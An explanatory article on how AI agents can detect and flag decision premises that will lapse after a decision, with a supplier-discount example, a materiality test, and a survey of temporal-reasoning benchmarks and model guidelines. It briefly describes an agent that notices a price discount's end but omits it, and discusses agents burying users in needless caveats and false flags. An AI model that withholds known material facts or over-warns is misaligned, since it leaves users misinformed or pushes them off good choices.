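# Teaching AI agents to flag premises that will expire after a decision

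## What an expiring premise is

An expiring premise is a fact that supports a decision today but will stop being true on a date that someone could already look up or work out. Discounts, age limits, visas and access tokens produce such premises. They matter for AI agents because agents now book, order and sign people up, and the effects of these choices continue after the facts behind them stop being true. An agent can therefore have every fact right when it decides and still leave its user with a bad contract.

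Suppose a small company asks an agent to choose a supplier for a service it will need for two years. The agent reads two price pages. Supplier A charges $80 a month and supplier B charges $95, each for a 24-month commitment. The agent recommends A because it is cheaper, and the company signs. According to a line under A's price table, the $80 includes a discount that ends after month 6. The agent read that line but did not mention it. A may not be cheaper over the full 24 months, depending on its price from month 7, which the company never asked about.

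An *agent* here is a language model that uses tools or takes actions for someone, beyond answering questions. A *premise* is a condition that must hold for a decision to be justified. The choice of A has several: the company needs the service for two years, A can deliver it, and A costs less than B. The last premise depends on the discount, which is the *expiring premise* because it holds when the decision is made and has a known or computable end date. The *lapse date* is the date it stops holding. If the contract starts on 1 January 2027, the lapse date is 1 July 2027.

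The *reliance period* is the time from a decision until its last intended effect, during which the decision's premises need to hold. For the company, it runs to the end of December 2028, so the discount covers six of the 24 months. A *stale premise* is one that has stopped holding while someone still relies on it. If the company's budget still uses the $80 figure in August 2027, the discount is a stale premise.

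A *flag* is a statement that tells the user which premise will expire, when, and what follows from that. Here the agent could have written that A's $80 includes a discount that ends after month 6, that the company would then be committed for another 18 months at a higher price, and that it should get the higher price in writing before signing. "Prices may change" is not a flag because it names neither the premise nor the date. "Discount ends after month 6" in a comparison table comes closer, but the user still has to notice that 18 months remain.

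Language researchers had a version of the lapse date well before they worked on AI agents. *Chronocept* (2025), a paper on how long statements stay valid, traces the idea to Takemura and Tajima, who in 2012 sorted tweets into "read now", "read later" and "expired", and to Almquist and Jatowt, who in 2019 proposed what amounts to an expiry date for sentences. In *Temporal Validity Change Prediction* (2024), Wenzel and Jatowt express the idea as a function TV(*s*, *t*), which is true if the information in statement *s* is valid at time *t* and false otherwise. A third of the statements they sampled contained at least two pieces of temporal information with different spans. Supplier A's page does too, with a discount that lasts six months and a commitment that lasts 24. These definitions cover only when a statement is valid, so judging whether a decision is in trouble also requires the reliance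 period.

### Already changed, might change, due to end

People call a fact "out of date" in situations that ask quite different things of an agent.

Sometimes the fact has already changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an assistant about cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions breaking a leg playing basketball. The second message does not mention cycling, but an assistant that now plans a bike commute is working from a stale premise. The evidence of the change is already in the conversation, and the agent must connect it to the older memory. Most published experiments on agents and outdated facts are of this kind.

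Sometimes the fact may change, but nobody can tell when. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) gives a fictional example. At 13:05 a user asks for a walk-in dinner at 20:30, and the assistant picks the best-rated restaurant within walking distance. At 18:40 the grid operator announces emergency works from 19:50 at the substation that supplies the restaurant's district. No amount of care at 13:05 would have kept the choice from being wrong by 20:30, because it was right when the assistant made it.

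Merimi and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the chance that a fact checked at the decision still holds at the action. If the fact changes at a constant rate λ, the probability that it still holds after a time Δ is e^(−λΔ). When Δ is the gap between deciding and acting, this probability is the limit, however fresh the evidence was at the decision. If supplier A might withdraw its service at a constant rate of 0.01 a month, the chance that it still offers the service after 24 months is e^(−0.24), or about 79%, even if the agent checked a minute before the company signed. Only later news can improve on this, and it has to arrive while the user can still change course.

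In the remaining situation, the only one that involves an expiring premise, a fact will stop being true on a date the agent can read or compute now. Barring some surprise, the discount holds in full through month 6 and then ends. The agent can get everything it needs for a warning before the company signs, so the ceiling does not justify failing to give one.

One premise can pass through all of these states in a single evening. Until 18:40 the user had no way to know that the restaurant would lose power. Between 18:40 and 19:50 the restaurant still had power, but the time of the outage had been published, so "the restaurant has power" was an expiring premise for anyone planning to eat there at 20:30. After 19:50 the premise was stale.

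The last of those steps can happen without any news. In the running example of *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a user books a health check for 6 May, with notes about fasting beforehand and bringing documents. On 5 June the user returns to the same conversation and asks how to plan the evening. The record hasn't changed, but the appointment date has passed, so the premise "the check-up is still ahead" has gone from expiring to stale. The date alone doesn't show whether the user attended, so Su and colleagues label the correct state "passed-unresolved". Their experiments after the appointment date therefore concern stale premises, although the date was on record from the start.

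It is easy to mistake a fact that is true now for one that will be true when the user needs it. *EviGraph* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends public services in Hong Kong, and opens with a family that wants occasional child care next month. A kindergarten at the same institution may have vacancies today, which is relevant but doesn't establish that the institution offers occasional care or that a place will be free next month. The system's benchmark includes 75 pairs of requests that contrast a current need with a future one while the source facts stay fixed. A current vacancy can support a recommendation for a kindergarten place now, but it leaves a request for a future date unresolved. The proper output is then "verify", which is different from ruling the kindergarten out.

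Strictly, the vacancy is a fact that might change, since it has no end date and another family could take the place this afternoon. As with the discount, the agent has evidence from one date but needs the fact to hold on a later one. With the discount, the agent can also say when the fact will stop being true.

*Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev et al., 2025) sorts questions into "evergreen" ones, whose answers stay the same over time, and "mutable" ones, whose answers change. This split doesn't distinguish changes with a known date from unpredictable ones. "What does supplier A charge?" is mutable whether A changes its prices unpredictably or publishes the date of an increase, but an agent can give its user a specific warning only if A has published the date.

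### Age, eligibility, contract terms and permissions

Real lapse dates are messier than "after month 6", even for age limits. In the US, a young adult can usually stay on a parent's health plan until 26. Suppose an agent tells a 25-year-old freelancer that she need not buy insurance this year because her mother's plan covers her. That cover probably won't end on her 26th birthday itself. According to *Getting your own health coverage when you turn 26*, a page on the US government's HealthCare.gov, cover under a parent's job-based plan usually ends during or shortly after the month of the birthday. Cover under a plan from the Marketplace, the public insurance exchange, lasts until 31 December of that year. The federal health agency CMS confirms the December date for federally facilitated Marketplace plans, while another HealthCare.gov page, *How to get or stay on a parent's plan*, adds that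 some states and plans have different rules. If the freelancer was born on 14 March 2001, she might lose her cover around the end of March 2027 under a job-based plan, or at the end of December under a Marketplace plan. The agent therefore needs to know the type of plan as well as her birth date, and for a job-based plan it has to get the exact day from the plan or the employer.

Eligibility often has a window, which can make a lapse less harmful. When the freelancer ages off a job-based plan, she can buy a Marketplace plan outside the yearly enrolment season, from 60 days before she loses cover until 60 days after. If her cover ends on 31 March 2027, she can enrol from 30 January to 30 May. Her right to enrol is itself an expiring premise, and it lapses later than the insurance. An agent that told her in February that she had until the end of May would be correct about her right to enrol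 but careless about a possible gap in cover. A plan that she picks after the loss can start on the first day of the following month, so if she enrolled on 20 May she would have no insurance in April or May.

US law already requires broadband providers to do part of what a flag does: their labels must show whether a price is introductory and, if so, what the customer will pay afterwards. *Empowering Broadband Consumers Through Transparency* (2026), an order from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, keeps that requirement but relaxes others. Staff who sell by phone no longer have to read out the whole label, but they must still tell the caller the introductory rate and how long it lasts, because these details "flag temporary pricing", in the FCC's words. A label does less than a flag in the sense used here, because it gives the premise and its duration but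 leaves the buyer to compare them with her own plans. The order also ends the requirement to publish labels in machine-readable form, so once that change takes effect, an agent may more often have to find the date on a page designed for people.

Permissions can last for minutes or years. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on short-lived ones such as presigned URLs, which are links that open a stored file for a limited time. It defines a link as valid from the moment of issue up to, but not including, that moment plus a fixed time-to-live. A link issued at 10:00 with a 15-minute time-to-live works at 10:05, but if an agent starts a 40-minute job at 10:05 and leaves the download until the end, the link will have expired.

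Permissions granted to people have more exceptions. A British firm might ask an agent to staff a year-long project, and the best candidate might have a visa that ends in month 8. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that the employer must do a follow-up check before a time-limited immigration permission expires. Another law firm, Kingsley Napley, mentions a 28-day grace period for employers who use the government's Employer Checking Service.

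Permission to work can also outlast its original end date. The UK Home Office's draft *Employer's guide to right to work checks* (2026) says that a worker whose application has been refused normally has 14 days to request an administrative review. Any earlier permission continues during those days and, if the worker makes the request, until the review is over. If the Home Office accepts a late request, permission resumes only from the day of acceptance, and the worker may not work between the deadline and that day. An accurate flag therefore includes both the date the permission ends and the step the worker can take before then to extend it.

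### Where the end date hides

The supplier's discount could reach the agent by several routes, and some make the lapse much easier to miss.

The user may include the expiry date in the request, as in "A is offering us six months at a discount, which one should we take for two years?" The agent then only has to use what it was told. The date may also be in a document the agent read, as in the original story, where it was one line on a price page that the agent had opened to find a different number. An agent that summarises the page as "A: $80, B: $95" loses the date before comparing the offers.

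In other cases the expiry date isn't stated and the agent has to compute it. A's terms might give the discount "for the first six billing periods", with the start date in a separate order form. The agent also has to compute the presigned URL's expiry when the service supplies an issue time and a time-to-live. The same applies to a UK employer's legal defence against a penalty for illegal working, which normally lasts six months from the date on an official notice when the employer relies on the Employer Checking Service. The arithmetic is easy, but the agent has difficulty noticing that it needs to calculate a date.

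The end date that depends on general knowledge is probably the hardest to spot. The freelancer says she is 25 and on her mother's plan. She doesn't mention an age limit, and the documents in the conversation may not either. The agent has to supply the rule itself, combine it with her birth date, and find out which kind of plan her mother has. A rule the agent remembers can also be out of date. On 31 October 2024, the Home Office stopped issuing biometric residence permits, the cards that used to show a migrant's status, and an employer can no longer accept an expired one as proof of the right to work. If an agent learned the older practice and tells the firm to take the lapse date from the worker's card, it could produce a specific flag with the wrong date.

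## Deciding which expiries deserve a flag

An agent that reads a price page, a contract and a visa record may find a dozen end dates, most of them irrelevant to the user's decision. Supplier A's page might also mention that a free add-on ends in March and that a referral bonus runs until April. Listing every date would not help the user, so the agent needs a rule for flagging the discount's expiry but not the add-on's.

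### Six dates in the life of a decision

Merimi and colleagues describe a decision using six timestamps. Here they are for the supplier story, with invented dates for the weeks before the contract starts.

| Timestamp | What happens | Supplier story |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence written | A source records the fact | A publishes its prices, 1 December 2026 |
| Evidence verified | Someone last checks the fact | The agent opens the page, 10 December |
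| Decision | The agent chooses | The agent recommends A, 10 December |
| Revision deadline | The last chance to change the choice passes | The company signs, 18 December |
| Action | The choice takes effect | The service starts, 1 January 2027 |
| Outcome | Someone can judge the result | The company adds up its bills, end of December 2028 |

The gaps between these dates limit what fresh evidence can guarantee. If a fact has a 1% chance of changing each day, regardless of how long it has already lasted, the chance that it survives 30 days is 0.99^30, or about 0.74. If the fact can change at any moment, rather than in daily steps, the chance is e^(−λτ), where λ is the rate of change and τ is the time since someone checked the fact. With λ = 0.01 per day and τ = 30 days, that is e^(−0.3), again about 0.74.

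At the moment of action, the time since the last check has two parts. Merimi and colleagues call the time from verification to decision the freshness gap, and the time from decision to action the execution gap. The chance that the fact still holds is therefore

e^(−λ × freshness gap) × e^(−λ × execution gap).

The first factor can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only if the agent checks the fact at the moment it decides. So the product can't exceed the second factor, which is the *freshness ceiling*. If the agent's evidence is ten days old when it decides and the user acts 30 days later, the fact has a 67% chance of still holding when the user acts. A new check at the moment of decision raises this to 74%, and further checks that day can't raise it more.

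The ceiling drops as a decision depends on more facts. If the facts change independently, their rates add up, so the chance that three such facts all hold for 30 days is at most 41%. Merimi and colleagues acknowledge that a constant rate is a simplification, since real facts change in bursts.

A constant rate is the wrong model for a scheduled lapse. Suppose an agent knows only that discounts like A's last six months on average and sets λ to one sixth a month. It would give the discount a 43% chance of surviving five months and a 14% chance of surviving twelve. But A has published the terms, so the correct probabilities are 100% and zero, leaving aside surprises such as A going bankrupt. The probability stays at 1 until the lapse date and is 0 from then on.

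That step makes the problem easier. The agent can't extend the discount, but it can remove the risk when it decides on 10 December by counting 18 months at the higher price and choosing accordingly.

### The test for a material expiry

In the theory of Merimi and colleagues, news should overturn a decision only if the disruption it reports overlaps the user's activity and stops the chosen option being the best. Much the same condition works for an expiry the agent knows about in advance. An expiry is *material* if it falls within the reliance period and either changes the best choice or requires someone to act.

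To apply the test, the agent makes the choice twice, first assuming the premise holds throughout and then accounting for its expiry. Suppose A's price from month 7 is $120. If the discount lasted for the whole contract, A would cost 24 × $80 = $1,920 and B would cost 24 × $95 = $2,280, so the agent would choose A. When the discount expires after month 6, A costs 6 × $80 + 18 × $120 = $2,640. B is then cheaper by $360, so the expiry is material.

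The same discount may not matter to another customer. For a commitment of *n* months, where *n* is more than six, A costs $480 + $120 × (*n* − 6) and B costs $95 × *n*. They cost the same at 9.6 months.

| Commitment | A | B | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $480 | $570 | A |
| 8 months | $720 | $760 | A |
| 10 months | $960 | $950 | B |
| 24 months | $2,640 | $2,280 | B |

A company that needs the service for eight months will see its price rise by half in month 7 and should choose A anyway. If its budget can cover two months at $120, it doesn't have to do anything about the increase, and a warning about the discount would be a *false flag*, a flag about an expiry that is not material to the decision. The agent still has to give the correct total of $720, which needs no warning, because "A costs $80 a month" is misleading for eight months too.

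Sometimes the choice is still right after a premise expires, but someone has to act. Suppose A let customers leave after month 6 with 30 days' notice. The company could then take A for six months and B for the other 18, for a total of $2,190 if B's price hasn't changed. That is $90 less than B alone, so the company should start with A. But someone there must give notice by 1 June 2027, and each month of delay costs $25.

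The agent may not have all the inputs the test needs. If the page doesn't list the price from month 7, the agent can calculate the break-even price instead. Over 24 months, A stays cheaper only if the later price is below $100 a month. The user's other preferences also matter, and the agent can't find them on a price page. For example, a company that values A's better support at more than $15 a month should choose A even at $2,640.

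### Load-bearing assumptions

Planners worked on a harder version of this problem long before AI agents existed. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army. The Army was planning up to 30 years ahead, and the end of the Cold War had made it risky to plan for a single likely future based on current trends. Planners using the method start with the plan and identify its assumptions.

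Dewar and colleagues call an assumption important if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan, which is the same as the "make the choice twice" test. Dewar calls these assumptions "load-bearing" in a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*. The planners then set a time horizon, the furthest date the plan considers, and look for plausible events within it that would break each assumption. For the vulnerable assumptions, they define *signposts*, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate a change in how vulnerable the assumption is, *shaping actions*, which are meant to prevent the failure or bring it about, and *hedging actions*, which prepare for it.

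For the supplier contract, the load-bearing assumption is that A costs less than B, and the horizon is 24 months. One shaping action is to ask A for a longer discount. The two suppliers cost the same at 15 discounted months, and A is cheaper beyond that. A hedging action is to negotiate a right to leave after month 6. The signpost is a calendar date, so it hardly needs defining. RAND's planners had to watch for events that might never happen, but someone who relies on an expiring premise knows when it will fail and can choose the response in advance.

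The difficult part for RAND was finding the assumptions. Few organisations write them down, so planners have to recover them from documents, interviews and observation. RAND's description of the 2002 book traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had "forgotten" they were making. An agent could avoid some of this recovery work by recording its premises while it decides. Dewar and colleagues write that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful.

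*From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a human expert and an AI assistant keep a shared record of the premises behind a decision. Each premise has a status: draft, contested, committed or rejected. The assistant may take a consequential action only if every premise the action depends on is committed, or if the expert overrides the block and the system logs the risk.

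In one example, a physics teacher is about to move a student on to harder material because the student scored 85% on practice drills. The decision rests on the premise that a high drill score means the student can apply the idea elsewhere. In class, the student can't explain why forces are equal and opposite, so the premise becomes contested. The assistant proposes a short test where the student teaches the idea back. The student fails, and the teacher goes over the explanation again before moving on.

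As it stands, this safeguard wouldn't catch the supplier's discount, because none of the four statuses has an end date. On 10 December the evidence for "A charges $80 a month" is excellent, so the company would mark the premise as committed, the block would lift, and the company would sign. A simple repair would be to date the status ("committed until 1 July 2027") or to word the premise so that it covers the whole reliance period ("A costs less than B from January 2027 to December 2028"). The second is probably better, because anyone looking for evidence for that sentence has to look up the price from month 7. Jain and colleagues argue for their design and list predictions that would test it, but they report no experiments, so its benefits remain a hypothesis.

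### What a flag contains, and when to do something else

Jain and colleagues would show the expert only a small "decision slice": the load-bearing premise, the evidence against it, what changes if the premise fails, and one or two ways to resolve the matter. Add the dates and this is close to a good flag. A useful flag gives the premise, the lapse date, the consequence, the last date to act and an alternative. For the supplier contract, the agent might write:

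> A's $80 a month is a discount that ends on 1 July 2027. You would then pay $120 a month until December 2028. Over the 24 months, A costs $2,640 and B costs $2,280. You can't switch after you sign on 18 December, so I'd choose B unless A extends the discount to more than 15 months.

The last date to act is easy to confuse with the lapse date. Here they are more than six months apart, so a reminder on 30 June 2027 would be accurate but far too late. Likewise, the freelancer who is about to turn 26 needs to choose a new plan before her cover ends, even though her right to enrol lasts longer.

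In this example the agent has also changed its recommendation, because it knows how long the company needs the service and what A will charge, and those facts make B the better choice. If it recommended A with a warning, the company would have to correct a mistake the agent had already found. A flag without a changed recommendation suits cases like the contract with an exit after month 6, where A is still the right choice and someone has to remember the notice date.

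If the agent doesn't know the reliance period, it may need to ask. Suppose the company needs the service for either eight months or 24, the agent thinks these equally likely, and both suppliers offer either length at the same monthly prices. Recommending A would cost $360 too much in the long case, or $180 on average. Recommending B would cost $40 too much in the short case, or $20 on average. An answer would avoid both mistakes, so asking is worth at most $20 more than recommending B straight away. That easily justifies one short question in a conversation, but not holding up the purchase for a week while the manager is on holiday. In that case, the agent should recommend B and state its assumption.

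Holding off on signing makes sense when the agent has the authority to sign but lacks a fact the decision depends on. If A's page gives no price from month 7 onward, the agent doesn't know whether that price is above or below $100. Nobody can undo the choice after the signature, so the agent should get the price first. But waiting can have a deadline too. If A's offer closes on 18 December, the agent should tell the company, because the offer is also an expiring premise.

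### What developers ask of their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI released the current version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI wants models to exercise good judgment in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. An expiry that the user never mentioned is one such situation.

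Three of the revised Spec's five values bear on volunteering information. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm requires a model to weigh the foreseeable effects of its actions. Honesty and transparency require it to tell the truth about its knowledge, conduct and doubts. Facilitating human agency means helping people understand their options and make their own choices. A price rise with a published date is easy to foresee, and a company that doesn't know about it can't make an informed choice.

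*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a more relevant passage. OpenAI wants GPT to consider how a user might respond to "relevant information, overlooked consequences" or a chance to think more carefully. When appropriate, GPT "can surface these considerations and help the user reflect", but it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. In the supplier example, this supports telling the company about month 7 and recommending B, but rules out quietly ordering B when the company asked for A.

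However, the words "can" and "when appropriate" permit a flag without clearly requiring one, and the passage's example is an angry email that the user might regret sending. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the revision is that many of its added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Deciding whether to mention a $40 difference in month 7 is an ordinary but difficult case.

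Other OpenAI guidance covers similar situations. An earlier version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) told the assistant to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. That applies to the company that may need eight months or 24. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. On 10 December, the premise that A is discounted is neither false nor unsupported, so a model could follow guidance about such premises perfectly and still not mention the discount's end date.

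Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizes character and virtue, which Mowshowitz contrasts with the principles and rules of action in OpenAI's Spec. He thinks the October revision has, if anything, widened the contrast.

A published norm is also weak evidence of how a model behaves. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The Spec is a reason to expect an agent to flag expiries, but anyone who needs that behaviour will have to test the agent for it.

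Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" to a level that users can explicitly override. Eighteen months at $120 are arguably a side effect of signing for $80, so a user tired of such notices could tell the agent to stop giving them.

### The cost of too many caveats

If an agent attaches six end dates to every answer, the user may skip them all, including the one that matters. Each warning takes attention, and it is easy to overstate how much a missed warning would have helped, because in hindsight everyone knows which date mattered.

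Comparing expected costs makes the objection more precise. Let *p* be the chance that an expiry is material and the user would otherwise miss it, *a* the chance that the user acts on a flag, *L* the loss that acting would avoid, and *c* the cost of the flag to the user. The agent should flag the expiry if *p* × *a* × *L* exceeds *c*. In the supplier case, *L* is $360. If the company acts on half of such flags and reading one takes a minute of a manager's time at $60 an hour, *c* is $1 and the agent should flag the expiry whenever *p* is above about 0.6%.

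That threshold seems too low. On these numbers an agent should mention almost any end date that could affect a contract of this size, which is the behaviour that users complain about. The calculation counts only reading time in *c*, but each needless flag may also make the user less likely to act on the next one. Suppose a manager acts on a warning 80% of the time when it appears alone, but only 40% of the time when it appears with nine irrelevant ones. The nine extra warnings then cost 0.4 × $360 = $144 in expected losses, or $16 each, which is 16 times the cost of reading one.

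A false flag can also lead someone to give up a good choice. The company with the eight-month need might read that A's price rises by half in month 7, switch to B and pay $40 more. Similarly, in experiments by Merimi and colleagues, weaker models often abandoned correct decisions after news that didn't affect them. Those experiments tested how models react to unpredictable changes, so they don't measure how people respond to a scheduled date.

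Jain and colleagues build the same trade-off into their proposal. Their assistant should raise a question only when the expected reduction in decision-relevant uncertainty outweighs the burden of the interaction, and they warn that indiscriminate challenge has downsides too. They don't quantify that burden, though the comparison depends heavily on it. The 80% and 40% above are made up for illustration. If the second figure were 75%, each extra warning would cost $2, and an agent that flags fairly often would be the right choice. A test can measure how often an agent raises false flags, but learning how quickly users stop reading them would require observing real users over weeks.

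The other inputs are uncertain in ways that depend on the subject. If a project worker's visa lapses, the loss may include a legal penalty and an empty post in month 8, so even a small chance of missing the lapse justifies a one-sentence flag. A flag is almost never justified for a $5 add-on. The agent also has to estimate *p* itself, and if it misjudges which expiries matter, it will misapply the formula even when someone has set the other values carefully.

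The materiality test removes many candidates before any of this arithmetic. The free add-on and the referral bonus fail it if the company has no use for them. When a price will expire, the agent can often include that in the comparison without making it longer. "A: $2,640, B: $2,280, both over 24 months" is about as short as "A: $80, B: $95", and a manager who reads only that line will still pick the cheaper supplier.

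## What temporal reasoning benchmarks measure

To warn the company about supplier A's discount, an agent has to find "after month 6" on the price page, work out that the discount stops on 1 July 2027, know that discounts are usually temporary, and recognize that a different price applies afterwards. Researchers have mostly tested these skills separately. Good models calculate accurately when a question supplies the dates, but they do much worse when they have to find the date themselves or choose between the old and new versions of a rule.

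### Reading dates and computing intervals

*Test of Time* (Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) uses invented facts so a model can't answer from memory. A typical question lists made-up entities and the years in which some relation held between them, then asks which entity the relation held for in a given year. A separate set of questions tests only date arithmetic. *TimE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes its material from Wikipedia, news and long conversations. Its easier tasks involve finding a date or computing a duration, and its harder ones involve whole timelines.

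Texts often refer to an event instead of giving its date. In *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles*, Wang and Dong (2026) test whether models can work out dates from a historical event combined with calendar clues. A puzzle in this style might describe a date as a Sunday in July, after the 15th, in the year of the first Moon landing. To get credit, a model has to give both matching dates, 20 and 27 July 1969, and no others.

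GPT-5, the best of 13 models from 2025, solved 55.3% of the 600 puzzles without tools. Wang and Dong then rewrote the puzzles so that each clue spelled out its dates, and GPT-5 solved 84.7%. About two thirds of its failures went away once it no longer had to connect an event to a date. Web search helped every model they tried it on, but nearly always less than the rewriting did. A code interpreter, which lets a model run calculations, made GPT-5 slightly worse on the original puzzles.

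The same problem arises if the supplier's discount runs for six billing periods from a start date given in a separate order form. An agent that uses the wrong start date will get the wrong expiry date, even with a calendar tool.

The calculation is the easier part. *Benchmarking Multilingual Temporal Reasoning in LLMs* (Mazzia, Pollastrini and colleagues, 2026) describes the Temporal Reasoning Dataset, built at Amazon to test models on date and time questions in ten languages. One item gives the date as 23 February 2025 and asks for the second occurrence, not counting today, of something that recurs every seven days. The answer is 9 March. An agent that counts A's billing periods has to do the same kind of sum.

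Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 97.3% of the medium-difficulty calculation questions correctly in English and 90.3% in Hindi. Mixtral 8x7B, a weaker model, got 64.9% in English. These models are from 2023 and 2024, and Mazzia and colleagues told them to answer without reasoning step by step, so the scores probably understate what a current agent can do. Accuracy fell steadily as the intervals grew, for instance from offsets of one to four days to offsets of 32 to 64. Irrelevant sentences, such as a remark about a brother's new motorcycle, also lowered scores by amounts that varied unpredictably between models and tasks, and real price pages contain many irrelevant sentences.

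On questions about weekdays and the boundaries of weeks, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98% correctly in Hindi and 38% in English. Most models did much worse on these questions for years after 2050, while their date arithmetic stayed stable. Mazzia and colleagues infer that the models had memorized which dates fall on which weekdays rather than calculating them. Few contracts signed today run past 2050, and an agent can look up a weekday with one line of code.

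### The deadline study

An agent also has to compare the date it has found with another date. Marín (2025), in *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs*, tested whether eight small models, with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters, could tell that a deadline had passed. Marín notes that much larger models might behave differently.

The test had eight scenarios, and the deadline had already passed in four of them. In one, a hazardous-materials team must deploy within 20 minutes of an alert that went out 25 minutes ago. The model is asked whether the team can still meet the protocol, and the correct answer is no. A model that says yes is relying on a stale premise. In another, a stroke patient must get a drug within 30 minutes of the first symptoms, which began 25 minutes ago, so the correct answer is yes. None of the scenarios involves a condition that holds now but will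 lapse after the decision.

Marín ran the scenarios with conversational prompts, then with structured prompts that required a yes-or-no answer. Marín also retested five of the models on the structured prompts after fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) with 200 synthetic examples.

| Model | Conversational | Structured | Structured, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 75% | 50% |
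| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 100% | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (7B) | 100% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Mistral (7B) | – | 62.5% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | – | 25% | 62.5% |
| Mamba (2.8B) | 45.5% | – | – |
| Jamba 1.5 mini (7B) | 0% | – | – |
| RWKV-6 (3B) | 0% | – | – |

Marín found that accuracy was either above 95% or below 50%, regardless of model size, and that changes in formatting alone moved it by 30 to 60 points. The models that failed completely recommended action every time, whether or not the deadline had passed. Marín suspects that this comes from the training data, where most descriptions of emergencies are followed by instructions and few by a statement that it is too late to act.

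With eight scenarios, each answer is worth 12.5 points. Phi-3-mini's drop from 100% to 75% is a difference of two answers, and a model that gets three quarters of such questions right in the long run would still get all eight right one time in ten. The models' answers also involved some randomness. Scores split into very high and very low only with the conversational prompts, while the structured scores range from 25% to 75%. Marín changed the formatting and also applied stricter rules for extracting answers in the structured test, so some of the drop may come from correct answers in the wrong form. The two scores of 0% are also odd, because a model that always says yes should be right about the four open deadlines and score 50%.

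Marín concludes that next-token prediction, the way language models learn from text, can't reliably teach them to respect deadlines, and that they need a separate component for checking time constraints. Eight questions for small models are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, particularly when four of the five fine-tuned models improved. Marín also didn't build the proposed component. The practical advice is better supported. Anyone testing an agent on deadlines should phrase each question in several ways, because a perfect score on one wording may not carry over to another.

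### How long a kind of fact lasts

An agent needs some sign that a fact will expire before it looks for an end date. People know that discounts last months and that a person's birthplace doesn't change. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) introduces a task that tests models for this knowledge, called fact duration prediction, in which a model estimates how long a given fact will stay true. The paper uses these estimates to decide when a question-answering system should not rely on its stored answer. If the system's information about who manages a football club is two years old, and such facts tend to last about a year, the system should look the answer up or lower its confidence.

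Wenzel and Jatowt's *Temporal Validity Change Prediction* tests how new information changes the estimate. A model reads a statement from Twitter and a follow-up, then judges whether the follow-up shortens, lengthens or doesn't change the time for which the statement stays valid. If someone writes "I'm waiting for my train" and then "it's an hour late", the first statement stays true for longer than a reader would have guessed. A's offer to extend its discount to 15 months would have the same effect on "A charges $80".

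Both papers tested models that are now several generations old, so their scores are little evidence of how current agents perform, and their ideas are more useful. A typical duration is a poor substitute for the date in a contract, as the constant-rate model of A's discount showed, but it can help an agent decide when to look for that date. An agent that knows discounts usually end within a year has a reason to search A's page for the end date before recommending a 24-month commitment.

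### Which rule applies on a given day

Finding the right version of a rule can be hard because the newest version doesn't always apply. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Chinese court deciding a dispute in 2023 about a guarantee from 2016. China's Civil Code took effect in 2021, but laws generally don't apply to earlier events, so the older statute may still govern the guarantee, subject to some exceptions.

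The benchmark consists of 51,956 real Chinese civil judgments, half decided under the older statutes and half under the Civil Code. A model reads the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and must name the provisions that apply. Its score for a case is the number of provisions it names in the correct version, divided by the number that either it or the court cites. If the court relied on two old provisions, and the model names one correctly but gives the Civil Code version of the other, it scores one half. If it also names an irrelevant provision, it scores one third.

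All nine models in the main experiment scored above 70% on new-law cases and below 25% on old-law cases. Newer models narrowed the gap without closing it. These are average scores for some of the strongest:

| Model and reasoning effort | Old-law cases | New-law cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 1.4% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 13.5% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.4, high | 23.7% | 70.1% |
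| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 32.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 41.0% | 68.2% |

In the main experiment, 69% to 94% of each model's errors came from applying the Civil Code where an earlier law governed, and at most 14% came from the reverse mistake. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 40.6% on old-law cases at low reasoning effort and 32.9% at maximum.

In these cases, the rule has already changed, and the models tend to apply the current rule where an old one still governs. An agent that budgets $80 for August 2027 makes a similar error, because it applies today's version to a day that another version covers. But the results don't concern premises with a known future end date, and the models' mistake differs from relying on a stale premise, since the rule they apply is current.

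*norregel* (Nicolaysen, 2026) tests whether models can recall numbers in Norwegian law, such as tax rates, age limits and benefit amounts, as they stood on a stated date. An item might ask how many kroner a student grant was on a day in 2019. Nicolaysen has the dated history of each number, so the scoring can separate outdated answers, which were correct before the stated date, from answers that don't appear in the history.

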